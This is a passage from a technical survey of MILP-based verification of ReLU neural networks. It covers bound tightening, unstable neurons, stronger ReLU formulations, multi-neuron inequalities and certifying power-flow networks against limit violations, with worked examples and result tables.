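The comparison with earlier verifiers is less direct. The method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that produces a chosen wrong class. But the Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so different computers may explain part of the gap. No code was available for the four earlier MILP verifiers, including Fischetti and Jo's, so Tjeng and colleagues inferred from the ablation that their method would be at least ten times faster than any of them.

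Speed also depended on the solver. With Gurobi, the average time on the network with 4,804 ReLUs was 3.5 seconds, and no image timed out. With GLPK, a free solver, the average was 36 seconds, and almost 4% of the images timed out.

The number of unstable neurons predicted running time better than network size did. The networks below all classify MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1. "Certified" training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case error, and "adversarial" training uses counterexamples found by an attack.

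| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, mean | Classes ruled out by bounds, mean | Mean time | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | none |
| small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | none |
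| one layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 16.45% |

The first two networks have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long to check as the other. The network with 48,064 ReLUs was faster to check than the one with 500. These two networks have about the same number of unstable neurons, but the bounds never ruled out any class for the smaller one.

One exception to the pattern is a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, which had 1,906 unstable ones on average but took only 15 seconds per image. It misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, and these need no search for a counterexample, which may explain part of the speed. The networks also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of unstable neurons.

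Still, the results made stability a training goal. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) argues that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching.

### Using limits on the output

The methods so far bound each neuron by working forward from the input. Grimstad and Andersson also used limits on the output. They studied networks that stand in for a complicated formula inside a larger optimisation problem, where other constraints often restrict what the network may output. An input that leads to a forbidden output can't be part of a solution, so the neuron bounds don't have to cover it.

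The same idea applies to verification, because the search for a counterexample only concerns inputs whose outputs violate the claim. In the two-neuron example, a counterexample to the claim y ≤ 2.5 must have y > 2.5. The first relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be greater than 0.5. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must then be greater than −0.5. For this search, the lower bound on each neuron therefore rises from −2 to −0.5.

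With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the relaxation gives h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4 for each neuron. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This bound proves, without branching, that no counterexample exists. Without the backward step, the solver had to split the problem into cases to reach the same conclusion.

In one test problem, Grimstad and Andersson optimised the production of an oil field, using ten ReLU networks to model the flow of oil, gas and water through pipes. They report that the solver quickly found a proven optimum with bound tightening but found no feasible solution without it. They also stress that time spent on tightening can cancel the time saved in the main search.

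### When tightening repays its cost

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off on 96 MNIST networks. They computed bounds with full MILPs, with linear programs, and with a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same bound, which is even cruder than interval arithmetic. The solver had up to an hour for each bound.

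The linear programs gave bounds close to those from the full MILPs, with much less computation. In the worst case, in networks with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear program's bound was twice the exact one. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

Badilla and colleagues then used each kind of bound in a verification problem where every pixel could change by up to 0.18. The best kind of bound depended on the network's depth.

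- On the shallower networks, even the crude formula worked well, and the solver came within 1% of a proven optimum with every kind of bound.
- On networks with two layers of 800 neurons, bounds from linear programs gave better results than the tighter ones from full MILPs.
- On the deepest networks, bounds from full MILPs gave the best results.

They recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, and suggest a hybrid that uses the crude formula in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and full MILPs in the deepest layers. Their comparison leaves out the time spent computing the bounds. This favours the slower methods if the bounds are used for only one query, but the time per query becomes small if they are reused for thousands. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses only linear programs, on the grounds that solving full MILPs quickly takes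 more time than it saves.

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that the popular fast methods all replace each ReLU with a linear relaxation, and that none of them can give tighter bounds than the linear programs do. Getting tighter bounds requires keeping at least some yes/no variables.

Their *rolling horizon* keeps those variables but makes each MILP smaller by including only the most recent layers. With a horizon of two layers, the bounds for layer 4 come from a MILP that starts at the outputs of layer 2, whose bounds are already known. This loses some information, because the MILP treats the outputs of layer 2 as independent of each other, but the number of yes/no variables in each MILP no longer grows with depth. The solver also stops as soon as it has proved a neuron stable, and it can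 work on all the neurons in a layer in parallel.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 85 MNIST problems from a public benchmark, using networks with about 756 hidden neurons on average. CROWN and α-CROWN are bound-propagation methods, which pass linear bounds through the layers and can run on graphics processors.

| Method | Unstable neurons, mean | Distance between l and u, mean |
|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 |
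| CROWN | 302 | 96 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 |
| full-depth MILP | 102 | 12.9 |
| rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 |

The rolling horizon removed 168 more yes/no variables per problem than α-CROWN did. Its bounds were also slightly tighter than those of the full-depth MILPs. The full-depth bounds would have been at least as tight if every search had finished, so the time limit probably cut some searches short.

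The setup ran the MILPs on 512 processor threads with a 30-second limit for each, so a single layer could take up to a minute even with every thread in use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard the main search would be without it. Zhao and colleagues report that their method solved some previously unsolved verification problems.

Controllers raise the same difficulty even when the network is small. An MILP that computes where a controlled system can be after ten time steps needs ten copies of the network, so a controller with 50 hidden neurons contributes 500. Loose bounds on the system's state after one step also widen the input domain of the next copy. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) applied several tightening methods to such problems and concluded that the choice of method matters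 for obtaining a certificate.

Bounds can also improve during the search, as in Reluplex. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that looks for neurons that have become stable on the part of the domain it is checking.

Tight bounds still matter for the leading tools. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, mainly uses bound propagation with its own branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool also uses a MILP for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

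### Adding unstable neurons on purpose

A cleaner test of whether unstable neurons cause the difficulty would change their number while keeping the network's function the same. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built a tool called ReluSplitter that does this. It relies on the fact that, for any number t,

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

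If z is greater than t, the first ReLU gives z − t and the second gives 0. If z is smaller, the first gives 0 and the second gives t − z. In both cases the right-hand side equals z. The tool takes a neuron that is always on, picks a t between its bounds l and u, and replaces the neuron with the two ReLUs on the right and a third in the next layer that combines their outputs to recover z. Both new ReLUs switch at z = t, so both are unstable.

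On the small domain where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, both neurons of the two-neuron example are always on, with z between 0.1 and 1.4. The relaxation is exact there and gives a maximum of 2. Splitting both neurons at t = 0.7 produces four unstable neurons. The network still computes the same function, but the first relaxation now gives about 2.37. Proving a claim such as y ≤ 2.1 therefore requires branching, whereas a single linear program was enough before the split.

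The split also makes the network larger, and the extra size alone could slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network, with the same number of extra neurons in the same places but weights that add no instability. They ran four verifiers on problems that were easy in their original form. The table gives running times, as multiples of the original network's time, for the two verifiers they tested on all four sets of problems.

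| Networks | Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Split, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
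| CIFAR-10, residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

In most rows, the extra size alone added little to the average time, while the unstable neurons multiplied it. The other two verifiers, Marabou and nnenum, showed the same pattern on the MNIST networks. Marabou failed to finish 13 of the 41 split problems in time, although it had solved all 41 originals. When Li and Nguyen gave 55 timed-out CIFAR-10 problems ten times as long, only seven were solved.

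The medians are much lower than the means, so a minority of problems account for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen attribute this to problems so easy that loading the software takes most of the time. Time limits make the slowdown look smaller, since a problem that runs out of time counts as slower only up to the limit.

Size alone can also slow verification. On the residual networks, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average with the control version, and it timed out on some control problems even though it solved both the original and split versions quickly. On the ACAS Xu networks, the split made almost no difference to α,β-CROWN. The number of unstable neurons therefore strongly affects difficulty but doesn't determine it, and the effect depends on how the verifier bounds and branches.

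The artificial neurons also come in pairs that always switch together, so each pair adds two yes/no variables but only one independent choice. A verifier that recognised the pairs could remove much of the added difficulty, whereas the unstable neurons of a trained network generally can't be simplified this way. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the competition adopted ReluSplitter problems in 2025 because many older benchmarks had become too easy or too hard to distinguish between verifiers. A new set followed in 2026.

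## Tighter formulations of the ReLU (from 2018)

In the two-neuron example, the big-M relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 even with the best possible neuron bounds, while the true maximum is 2. Extra inequalities can close that gap, and in this example they make branching unnecessary.

### What the big-M relaxation leaves out

Two formulations can describe the same ReLU exactly but have different relaxations. The formulation whose relaxation allows fewer combinations of values that the neuron can't produce gives tighter bounds.

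A convex relaxation that contains two true points must also contain every point on the line between them, even the false ones, so no convex relaxation can exclude every false point. The tightest one possible is the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the true points.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, looked for formulations that reach this limit for one neuron. They call a formulation *ideal* if the yes/no variables are 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. An ideal formulation always gives the hull. If a linear program has an optimum over such a region, it has one at a corner, so the relaxation of a single neuron gives the exact answer without branching.

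The big-M formulation is ideal for a neuron with one input but usually not for one with several, because its inequalities depend only on the weighted sum z and not on the separate inputs. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 has z = 0 at the input (1, −1), so the big-M relaxation allows it any output up to 1, as it does wherever z = 0. The hull allows only the true output, 0, because (1, −1) is a corner of the square and so doesn't lie between any two of its other points.

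The big-M relaxation's error can grow with the number of inputs. For a neuron that sums n inputs (n even), each between −1 and 1, Anderson and colleagues found corners where the big-M relaxation is too high by n/2 and the hull is exact.

### One inequality for every set of inputs

Consider a neuron with z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + c, where each input has its own lower and upper limit. Let pi and qi be the smallest and largest possible values of wi·xi. Anderson and colleagues keep h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and replace the two upper limits on h with one inequality for every set I of inputs:

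h ≤ [sum of wi·xi − pi(1 − b) over the inputs in I] + b·[c + sum of qi over the inputs not in I].

The true ReLU satisfies all of them.

- With b = 1, the right-hand side is z with some terms replaced by their largest possible values, so it is at least z.
- With b = 0, it is a sum of terms wi·xi − pi, none of which is negative, so it is at least 0.

The inequality becomes h ≤ z − l(1 − b) when I contains every input and h ≤ u·b when I is empty. The big-M formulation uses only these two members of the family.

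The full family is ideal and needs no variables beyond those of the big-M formulation. But it has one inequality for each subset of a neuron's inputs, which makes 2^n inequalities for n inputs, or about 10^30 for 100 inputs. Anderson and colleagues proved that every one is necessary when the neuron is unstable and all its weights are non-zero.

A solver can avoid listing them by adding an inequality only when its current solution violates it. Every inequality in the family has h on the left, so the one with the smallest right-hand side is the most violated. Each input adds wi·xi − pi(1 − b) to the right-hand side if it belongs to I and b·qi if it doesn't. We can therefore find the most violated inequality in one pass through the inputs by picking the smaller term for each. If h satisfies this inequality, it satisfies the whole family. Otherwise, the solver adds the inequality, called a *cut*,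 and solves the relaxation again.

The first relaxation of the two-neuron example had its optimum at (1, 0), with b1 = b2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. For neuron 1, both terms range from −1 to 1 and c is 0.

| Input | Amount added if in I | Amount added if not in I | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.75 | leave out |
| x2 = 0 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.75 | put in |

The smallest right-hand side is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and h1 = 1.5 violates it. The inequality for this set is h1 ≤ x2 + (1 − b1) + b1, which simplifies to

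h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The same calculation for neuron 2 gives

h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. The solver needs two linear programs, whereas branch and bound with the big-M formulation needed five.

### What the cuts gained

An older formulation, also ideal, splits each incoming value into an "on" part and an "off" part, which gives every neuron its own copy of the layer before it. This avoids the long list of inequalities, but a layer of 100 neurons that receives 100 values needs 10,000 extra variables. Anderson and colleagues derived their inequalities by eliminating these copies algebraically.

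They compared the formulations on 100 problems with a small convolutional MNIST network. Each problem was to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could make a randomly chosen wrong class score higher than the right one. Gurobi ran on one processor thread for up to 30 minutes per problem. It generates general-purpose cuts by default, so the comparison includes versions with and without them. The averages are a type of geometric mean, with timeouts counted as 1,800 seconds.

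| Version | Mean time | Mean optimality gap | Problems on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| big-M with the new cuts only | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |
| copies of the incoming values | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |

Solving with the new cuts was seven times faster than with Gurobi's own. The true factor may be larger, because the version with Gurobi's cuts ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems. But the formula for the constants treats the incoming values as independent, as interval arithmetic does, so the result doesn't show how much the cuts would help after linear programs had tightened the neuron bounds.

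On a larger network, Anderson and colleagues compared only the upper bounds available before branching. Without cuts, the average bound was 302 after 3 seconds. The new cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 but took 613 seconds, so the new cuts gave nearly the same improvement about 75 times faster. When stopped at 15 seconds, Gurobi's cuts had only reached 290. The formulation with copies didn't finish its first linear program within 30 minutes on any problem. But proving an image safe requires a bound below zero, so on a typical problem branching would still have to provide most of the reduction.

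### Neurons that move together

Combining exact relaxations of single neurons doesn't guarantee an exact relaxation of the network. Suppose a network outputs y − x1, where y is the output of the two-neuron example. A third neuron, ReLU(x1 + 1), is always on and can supply x1. On the four triangles of the square, the output is x1, x2, −x2 and −x1, so its true maximum is 1.

Even with every inequality in the family, the relaxation gives a bound of 2, the same as the big-M relaxation. At the centre of the square, it allows h1 = 1, because the centre is halfway between (1, 1), where h1 is 2, and (−1, −1), where h1 is 0. It also allows h2 = 1, because the centre is halfway between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But averaging the first pair of points gives h2 = 0, averaging the second pair gives h1 = 0, and no other average of true points gives h1 = h2 = 1 at the centre. The relaxation allows this combination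 because it describes each neuron separately.

Deeper layers have a further problem, because the inequalities treat a neuron's incoming values as independent. Suppose y feeds another neuron, ReLU(y − 1), whose true maximum is 1. If h1 and h2 can each be anything from 0 to 2, the neuron's upper bound u is 3. The relaxation allows an output of 1.5, even though the cuts in the first layer already limit y to 2. If a linear program first lowers u to 1, the relaxation gives a maximum output of exactly 1. Tighter formulations and tighter neuron bounds therefore complement each other.

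In the longer version of their paper, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the properties of single-neuron formulations may not carry over to the whole network, but say that stronger formulations of similar size usually make the whole problem faster to solve.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) called this kind of limit a barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. It applies to relaxations that bound each ReLU in terms of z alone. The tightest of these is equivalent to the big-M relaxation, so the barrier in the two-neuron example is 3.

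Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) replied that a relaxation of a single neuron can pass this barrier if it uses the neuron's inputs separately. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) describes their relaxation as the tightest possible convex relaxation of this type. It uses no yes/no variables, so it can be much faster than a MILP but is incomplete. In the two-neuron example, it lowers the bound from 3 to 2. For the network y − x1, however, it still gives 2 instead of 1, as does any method that relaxes the neurons one at a time over the whole square.

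### Grouping the inputs

Tsay and colleagues proposed formulations between big-M and the hull. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. Using one group is equivalent to the big-M formulation, and using one group per input gives the hull. The formulation adds one variable per group to each neuron.

For example, let z = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, with every input between −1 and 1, and group x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. At the input (1, 1, −1, −1), the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows outputs up to 2. The two group sums are 2 and −2, both at their limits, so the grouped formulation allows only 0. At (1, −1, 1, −1), both group sums are 0, so the grouped formulation allows outputs up to 2, as big-M does. The choice of groups therefore determines where the relaxation improves.

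Tsay and colleagues got good results from sorting the weights and grouping similar ones. The method solved fewer problems with random groups or groups that mixed large and small weights. Once linear programs had tightened the bounds, poorly chosen groups did worse than the big-M formulation.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The three tasks were finding the strongest attack within a limit on the total change to an image, verifying an image, and finding the smallest change that alters the class. The table shows five of the 19 sets of problems. The mean times, in brackets, cover only problems that all three formulations solved.

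| Task and network | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest attack, MNIST, two layers of 100 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| strongest attack, CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| verification, MNIST, smaller convolutional | 82 (199 s) | 92 (27 s) | 90 (52 s) |
| verification, CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |
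| smallest change, MNIST, two layers of 50 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |

Across all 19 sets, big-M solved 1,008 problems, the two-group formulation solved 1,251 and the four-group formulation solved 1,157. Tsay and colleagues state that their formulations solve 25% more problems than big-M, which is close to the 24% gain with two groups but well above the 15% gain with four. The two-group formulation solved at least as many problems as big-M in every set, but the four-group formulation solved fewer in two sets. In one series of tests, performance fell again from about seven groups onwards, because each linear program becomes larger and slower to solve.

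Tsay and colleagues used a stronger baseline than Anderson and colleagues did. In the verification and smallest-change tests, they used linear programs to tighten the bounds for all three formulations, so the gains are in addition to any from tighter bounds. Grouping requires more of these programs, six per neuron with two groups compared with two for big-M, but they bound each group's sum directly and so account for how the values within a group move together. In some of the attack problems, Tsay and colleagues also added the cuts of Anderson and colleagues to both the grouped and big-M formulations. The grouped formulations still did better than big-M with its best setting for how often to add cuts.

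### Neurons that need no yes/no variable

Some yes/no variables may be unnecessary, depending on whether the program minimises or maximises. Suppose the objective is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and one of those outputs, h, has a positive weight. Minimising pushes h down to its true value, as with absolute values, so the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are enough. Maximising pushes h up, so the program also needs the upper limits on h and their yes/no variable. For a negative weight, the two cases are reversed.

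In the two-neuron example, both weights are positive, so minimising y takes a single linear program with no yes/no variables, whereas an exact formulation for maximising y needs one for each neuron. If the output were h1 − h2, only neuron 1 would need a yes/no variable when maximising, and only neuron 2 when minimising.

The rule generally applies only to the last hidden layer. An earlier neuron's output can raise one neuron in the next layer and lower another, so leaving that output unconstrained from above or below is unsafe.

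Xu and colleagues built their encoding, SART, on this rule. They write each ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 and keep a binary variable only for the absolute values that need one. Two programs bound each neuron, one minimizing its value and the other maximizing it. Each unstable neuron in the previous layer needs a variable in only one of the two programs, which halves that layer's total across the pair. A single program may omit all of the layer's variables or none, depending on the signs of the weights.

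Xu and colleagues also argue that no complete encoding can use fewer variables unless P = NP. This is plausible only for encodings that have to work for all networks, because some individual networks need fewer. For example, the paired neurons that ReluSplitter creates could share one variable. And if every weight after the first layer is positive, minimising the output takes one linear program, however many layers there are.

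Their verifier, LayerABS, extends the saving to earlier layers. To bound the neurons that follow each layer, it treats that layer as the last hidden layer of a smaller network. It first tries bound propagation on the whole network. If that fails, it encodes the last two layers exactly and the earlier ones with linear bounds. It encodes the whole network exactly only if the claim is still undecided.

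To measure the effect of the sign rule alone, Xu and colleagues compared SART with a standard MILP on ten networks, using 100 images for each and a time limit of 2,000 seconds. SART reduced the mean time by 1.8% to 23.5%, with timeouts counted as 2,000 seconds, and solved one to six more images per network. Among the images that each method solved, SART's mean time was 10.0% to 34.4% lower.

These savings are modest for a method that removes half of a layer's variables, probably because branching on those variables doesn't help the solver. When a neuron's variable b is unnecessary, the big-M relaxation already has an optimal solution with h = max(0, z), and b can be set to 0 or 1 without changing the bound. Removing b therefore mainly makes the program smaller.

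As written in the paper, both encodings use one symmetric constant M per neuron instead of separate l and u. That choice severely slowed the verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake in their tests. The comparison treats the two encodings alike, but it doesn't show how much the sign rule would save with better constants.

The larger gains reported for LayerABS come mostly from parts other than the SART encoding. On a network with five layers of 50 neurons, MIPVerify (the verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake) took 600 seconds on average. LayerABS took 424 seconds with the standard encoding and 396 with SART, so the sign rule in SART accounts for 28 of the 204 seconds saved. Across six networks, adding SART to LayerABS reduced the mean time, including timeouts, by 2.8% to 8.6%.

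LayerABS was also up to 67% faster than β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier based on bound propagation. On the largest network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, it was only 6% faster, although it timed out on fewer images (25, compared with 41 for β-CROWN). Running β-CROWN on a graphics processor barely changed its times in these tests.

### Inequalities over several neurons

The only way past the limit on single-neuron relaxations, short of branching, is to bound several neurons together. For the two neurons of the example, consider the combination h1 + h2 − x1. On the four triangles it equals x1, x2, −x2 and −x1, and none of these exceeds 1. Therefore

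h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1.

This inequality immediately gives the exact maximum of 1 for the network y − x1, where the single-neuron inequalities gave 2. We had to consider all four on/off patterns to find the inequality. Tools that do this for every group of neurons can spend more time finding inequalities than they save in the search.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate such inequalities for only a few neurons at a time. Their method scores the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from those verifiers use in branching to decide which neuron to split. It then picks two or three neurons from one layer.

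1. For each neuron, it takes h minus a multiple of z, where the multiple is the slope of one of the neuron's linear bounds. With the upper bound in the two-neuron example, this gives h1 − z1/2 and h2 − z2/2.
2. It adds or subtracts these expressions in every combination that involves at least two neurons. Adding them in the example gives h1 + h2 − x1. Two neurons have 4 such combinations, three have 20 and four would have 72, which is why the method stops at three.
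3. It computes a bound on each combination for every on/off pattern of the selected neurons, and keeps the loosest of these bounds, since that one holds for all patterns.

Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on other neurons. The effect is similar to branching on the selected neurons in advance and keeping part of the result for the rest of the search.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and ran it on 344 queries about small changes to MNIST images, with a time limit of almost four hours per query. They used the joint inequalities only before the first split, because repeating the calculation throughout the search would have taken too long. The mean times cover the queries that each version solved.

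| Joint inequalities | Queries solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 202 | 751 s |
| a few selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

With joint inequalities for a few selected neurons, Marabou solved 49% more queries than without any. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 were on one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On many easy queries, the unmodified Marabou was faster because it skipped the extra calculation.

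The evidence for ordinary ReLU networks is indirect because every test network contained another kind of unit, most often the leaky ReLU, which outputs a small multiple of z instead of zero when z is negative. The version that covers nearly all neurons is Shmuel and Katz's own substitute for earlier multi-neuron methods. They leave comparisons with established tools such as PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work.

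Xu and colleagues compared PRIMA, which computes joint inequalities for groups of neurons throughout the network, with a version of LayerABS that encodes only the last three layers exactly. This version never falls back on the full network, so it is incomplete, like PRIMA. On six MNIST networks, it proved one to seven more images safe out of 100 than PRIMA did, in 32% to 45% less time. Keeping the yes/no variables of a few layers describes exactly how the values of their neurons depend on each other, which joint inequalities only approximate.

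## Worst-case violations of power-grid limits (2019–2020)

Each check in the image experiments covered a small box of inputs around a single picture. To find out whether a network respects a physical limit, an engineer has to check every input that can occur in operation. This domain is much larger, and more neurons switch on and off within it.

In 2019, Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to neural networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. Their safety criteria were *N-1 security*, which means that the grid stays within its limits after losing any single component, and *small-signal stability*, which means that it returns to steady operation after a small disturbance. Their test grids had 9, 14 and 162 nodes.

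For such a classifier, a MILP can find how far a grid state can change before its label changes. It can also find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered states that the network labels differently. Suppose the two-neuron example labels a state unsafe when y is at least 1.5. At (0.5, 0), y is 1, so the label is "safe". If a change is measured by the larger of the changes to x1 and x2, the smallest change that raises y to 1.5 is 0.25, so every state less than 0.25 from (0.5, 0) is also labelled safe.

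Such a certificate is useful because, as *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) points out, the inputs are typically measurements, which contain errors. But it doesn't prove that the label is correct, because the MILP describes only the network and not the grid. A network that wrongly labels a whole region as safe would still be certified.

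Networks for optimal power flow avoid part of this problem because their outputs are in megawatts, which the program can compare directly with the grid's limits.

### Optimal power flow in its linear form

The equations for alternating current (AC) are nonlinear. The *DC approximation* treats the size of the voltage as constant at every node and keeps only the voltage angles, which describe how far the voltage waves at different nodes are out of step. The power on a line is then proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. With this approximation, optimal power flow is a linear program. It minimises the total cost of generation under three kinds of constraint:

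- At every node, generation minus demand equals the power that leaves along the lines.
- The flow on each line stays within its limit in either direction.
- Each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.

With the full AC equations, the problem would no longer be a MILP. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an attempt on a 39-node grid that didn't reach a proven optimum within five hours.

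Multiplying the generation and demand at every node by a fixed matrix gives the flow on every line. For example, suppose three identical lines join three nodes in a triangle, with generator A at the first node, generator B at the second and a load of d MW at the third. Two thirds of A's output and one third of B's flow along the line from A to the load. This line can carry 60 MW, and the other two are never overloaded. Each generator can produce up to 100 MW. A's power costs 10 per MWh, B's costs 30, and d is between 60 and 100.

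If the generators produce a and b, then a + b = d, and the flow on the limited line is (2a + b)/3, which equals (2d − b)/3. Keeping it at or below 60 requires b ≥ 2d − 180. B is the expensive generator, so the cheapest solution uses as little of it as possible:

b = max(0, 2d − 180).

A supplies the whole load up to 90 MW. At 100 MW, A supplies 80 MW and B supplies 20 MW. The optimum is a ReLU function of the demand, so a network with one hidden neuron could reproduce it exactly. In larger grids, the optimum is still piecewise linear in the demands wherever it is unique.

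Venzke and colleagues trained their networks to predict the output of every generator except one, the *slack generator*, which supplies whatever demand the others don't meet. Supply therefore always matches demand, but the prediction errors add up in the slack generator's output, which may exceed its limits. In the triangle, A is the slack generator.

The matrix depends on which lines are in service, and Venzke and colleagues kept it fixed. Their results therefore don't cover the same grid after a line has failed.

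### The largest violation as a MILP

The program for generator limits contains the input domain, the big-M inequalities for the network and the equation for the slack generator. It maximises the largest violation of any generator's maximum or minimum. The program for line limits computes the flows with the matrix and maximises the largest excess over any line's limit. Both use extra yes/no variables to select the largest of several values, much as the encoding of max-pooling does. Extra neurons can also compute the largest value, because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p). *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) converts a set of possible violations into ReLU layers, so that a specialised verifier can find the worst one in a single run.

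Suppose a network for the triangle has learned too shallow a slope and predicts b = 1.5·ReLU(d − 90). At 100 MW, it sets B to 15 MW instead of 20. The slack generator then produces 85 MW, and the limited line carries (200 − 15)/3, or about 61.7 MW, so the worst-case violation is about 1.7 MW. A single linear program can find this value by the sign rule, because the neuron has a negative weight in the quantity being maximised.

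The real networks had 150 hidden neurons, and Venzke and colleagues used three techniques to make the MILPs manageable. During training, they gradually set the smallest weights to zero until only 20% were nonzero. They fixed the state of neurons that never switched in the data. They also tightened the neuron bounds with interval arithmetic, then linear programs, then full MILPs.

Removing weights can make a network much easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues describe an MNIST network on which the verifier could prove only 19% of images safe, with an hour for each. After training that favoured small weights and deleted the smallest ones, the verifier proved 89% safe with two minutes for each.

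### What the solver found

The tests covered seven grids with 9 to 300 nodes, all with the same load range and number of samples as the 39-node grid. The table compares the worst violation in the data with the worst the solver found, again averaged over five networks per grid.

| Nodes | Maximum total demand | Generator violation, data | Generator violation, solver | Line violation, data | Line violation, solver |
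|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 30 | 283 MW | 1.7 MW | 3.6 MW | 0.6 MW | 3.1 MW |
| 39 | 6,254 MW | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57 | 1,251 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0.0 MW | 0.0 MW |
| 118 | 4,242 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 | 7,239 MW | 228.0 MW | 1,563.3 MW | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 | 23,526 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

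On average, the solver's value was 6.7 times the worst case in the sampled data. The largest ratio, 32.7 for line violations on the 118-node grid, raises this average, and the median is 5.2. On the 9-node grid, which has only three loads, the worst case in the sampled data was within about 10% of the solver's value.

These ratios compare the solver with random sampling, which is a weak test. A local search that moves from each sample towards larger violations would probably have narrowed the gap. Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with a gradient-based attack on images and found a much smaller difference.

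The violations are large in engineering terms. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) gives the example of an acceptable network that exceeds no limit by more than 1%. A breach of 270.6 MW would meet that criterion only if the generator had a capacity of over 27,000 MW, more than four times the total demand of the 39-node grid.

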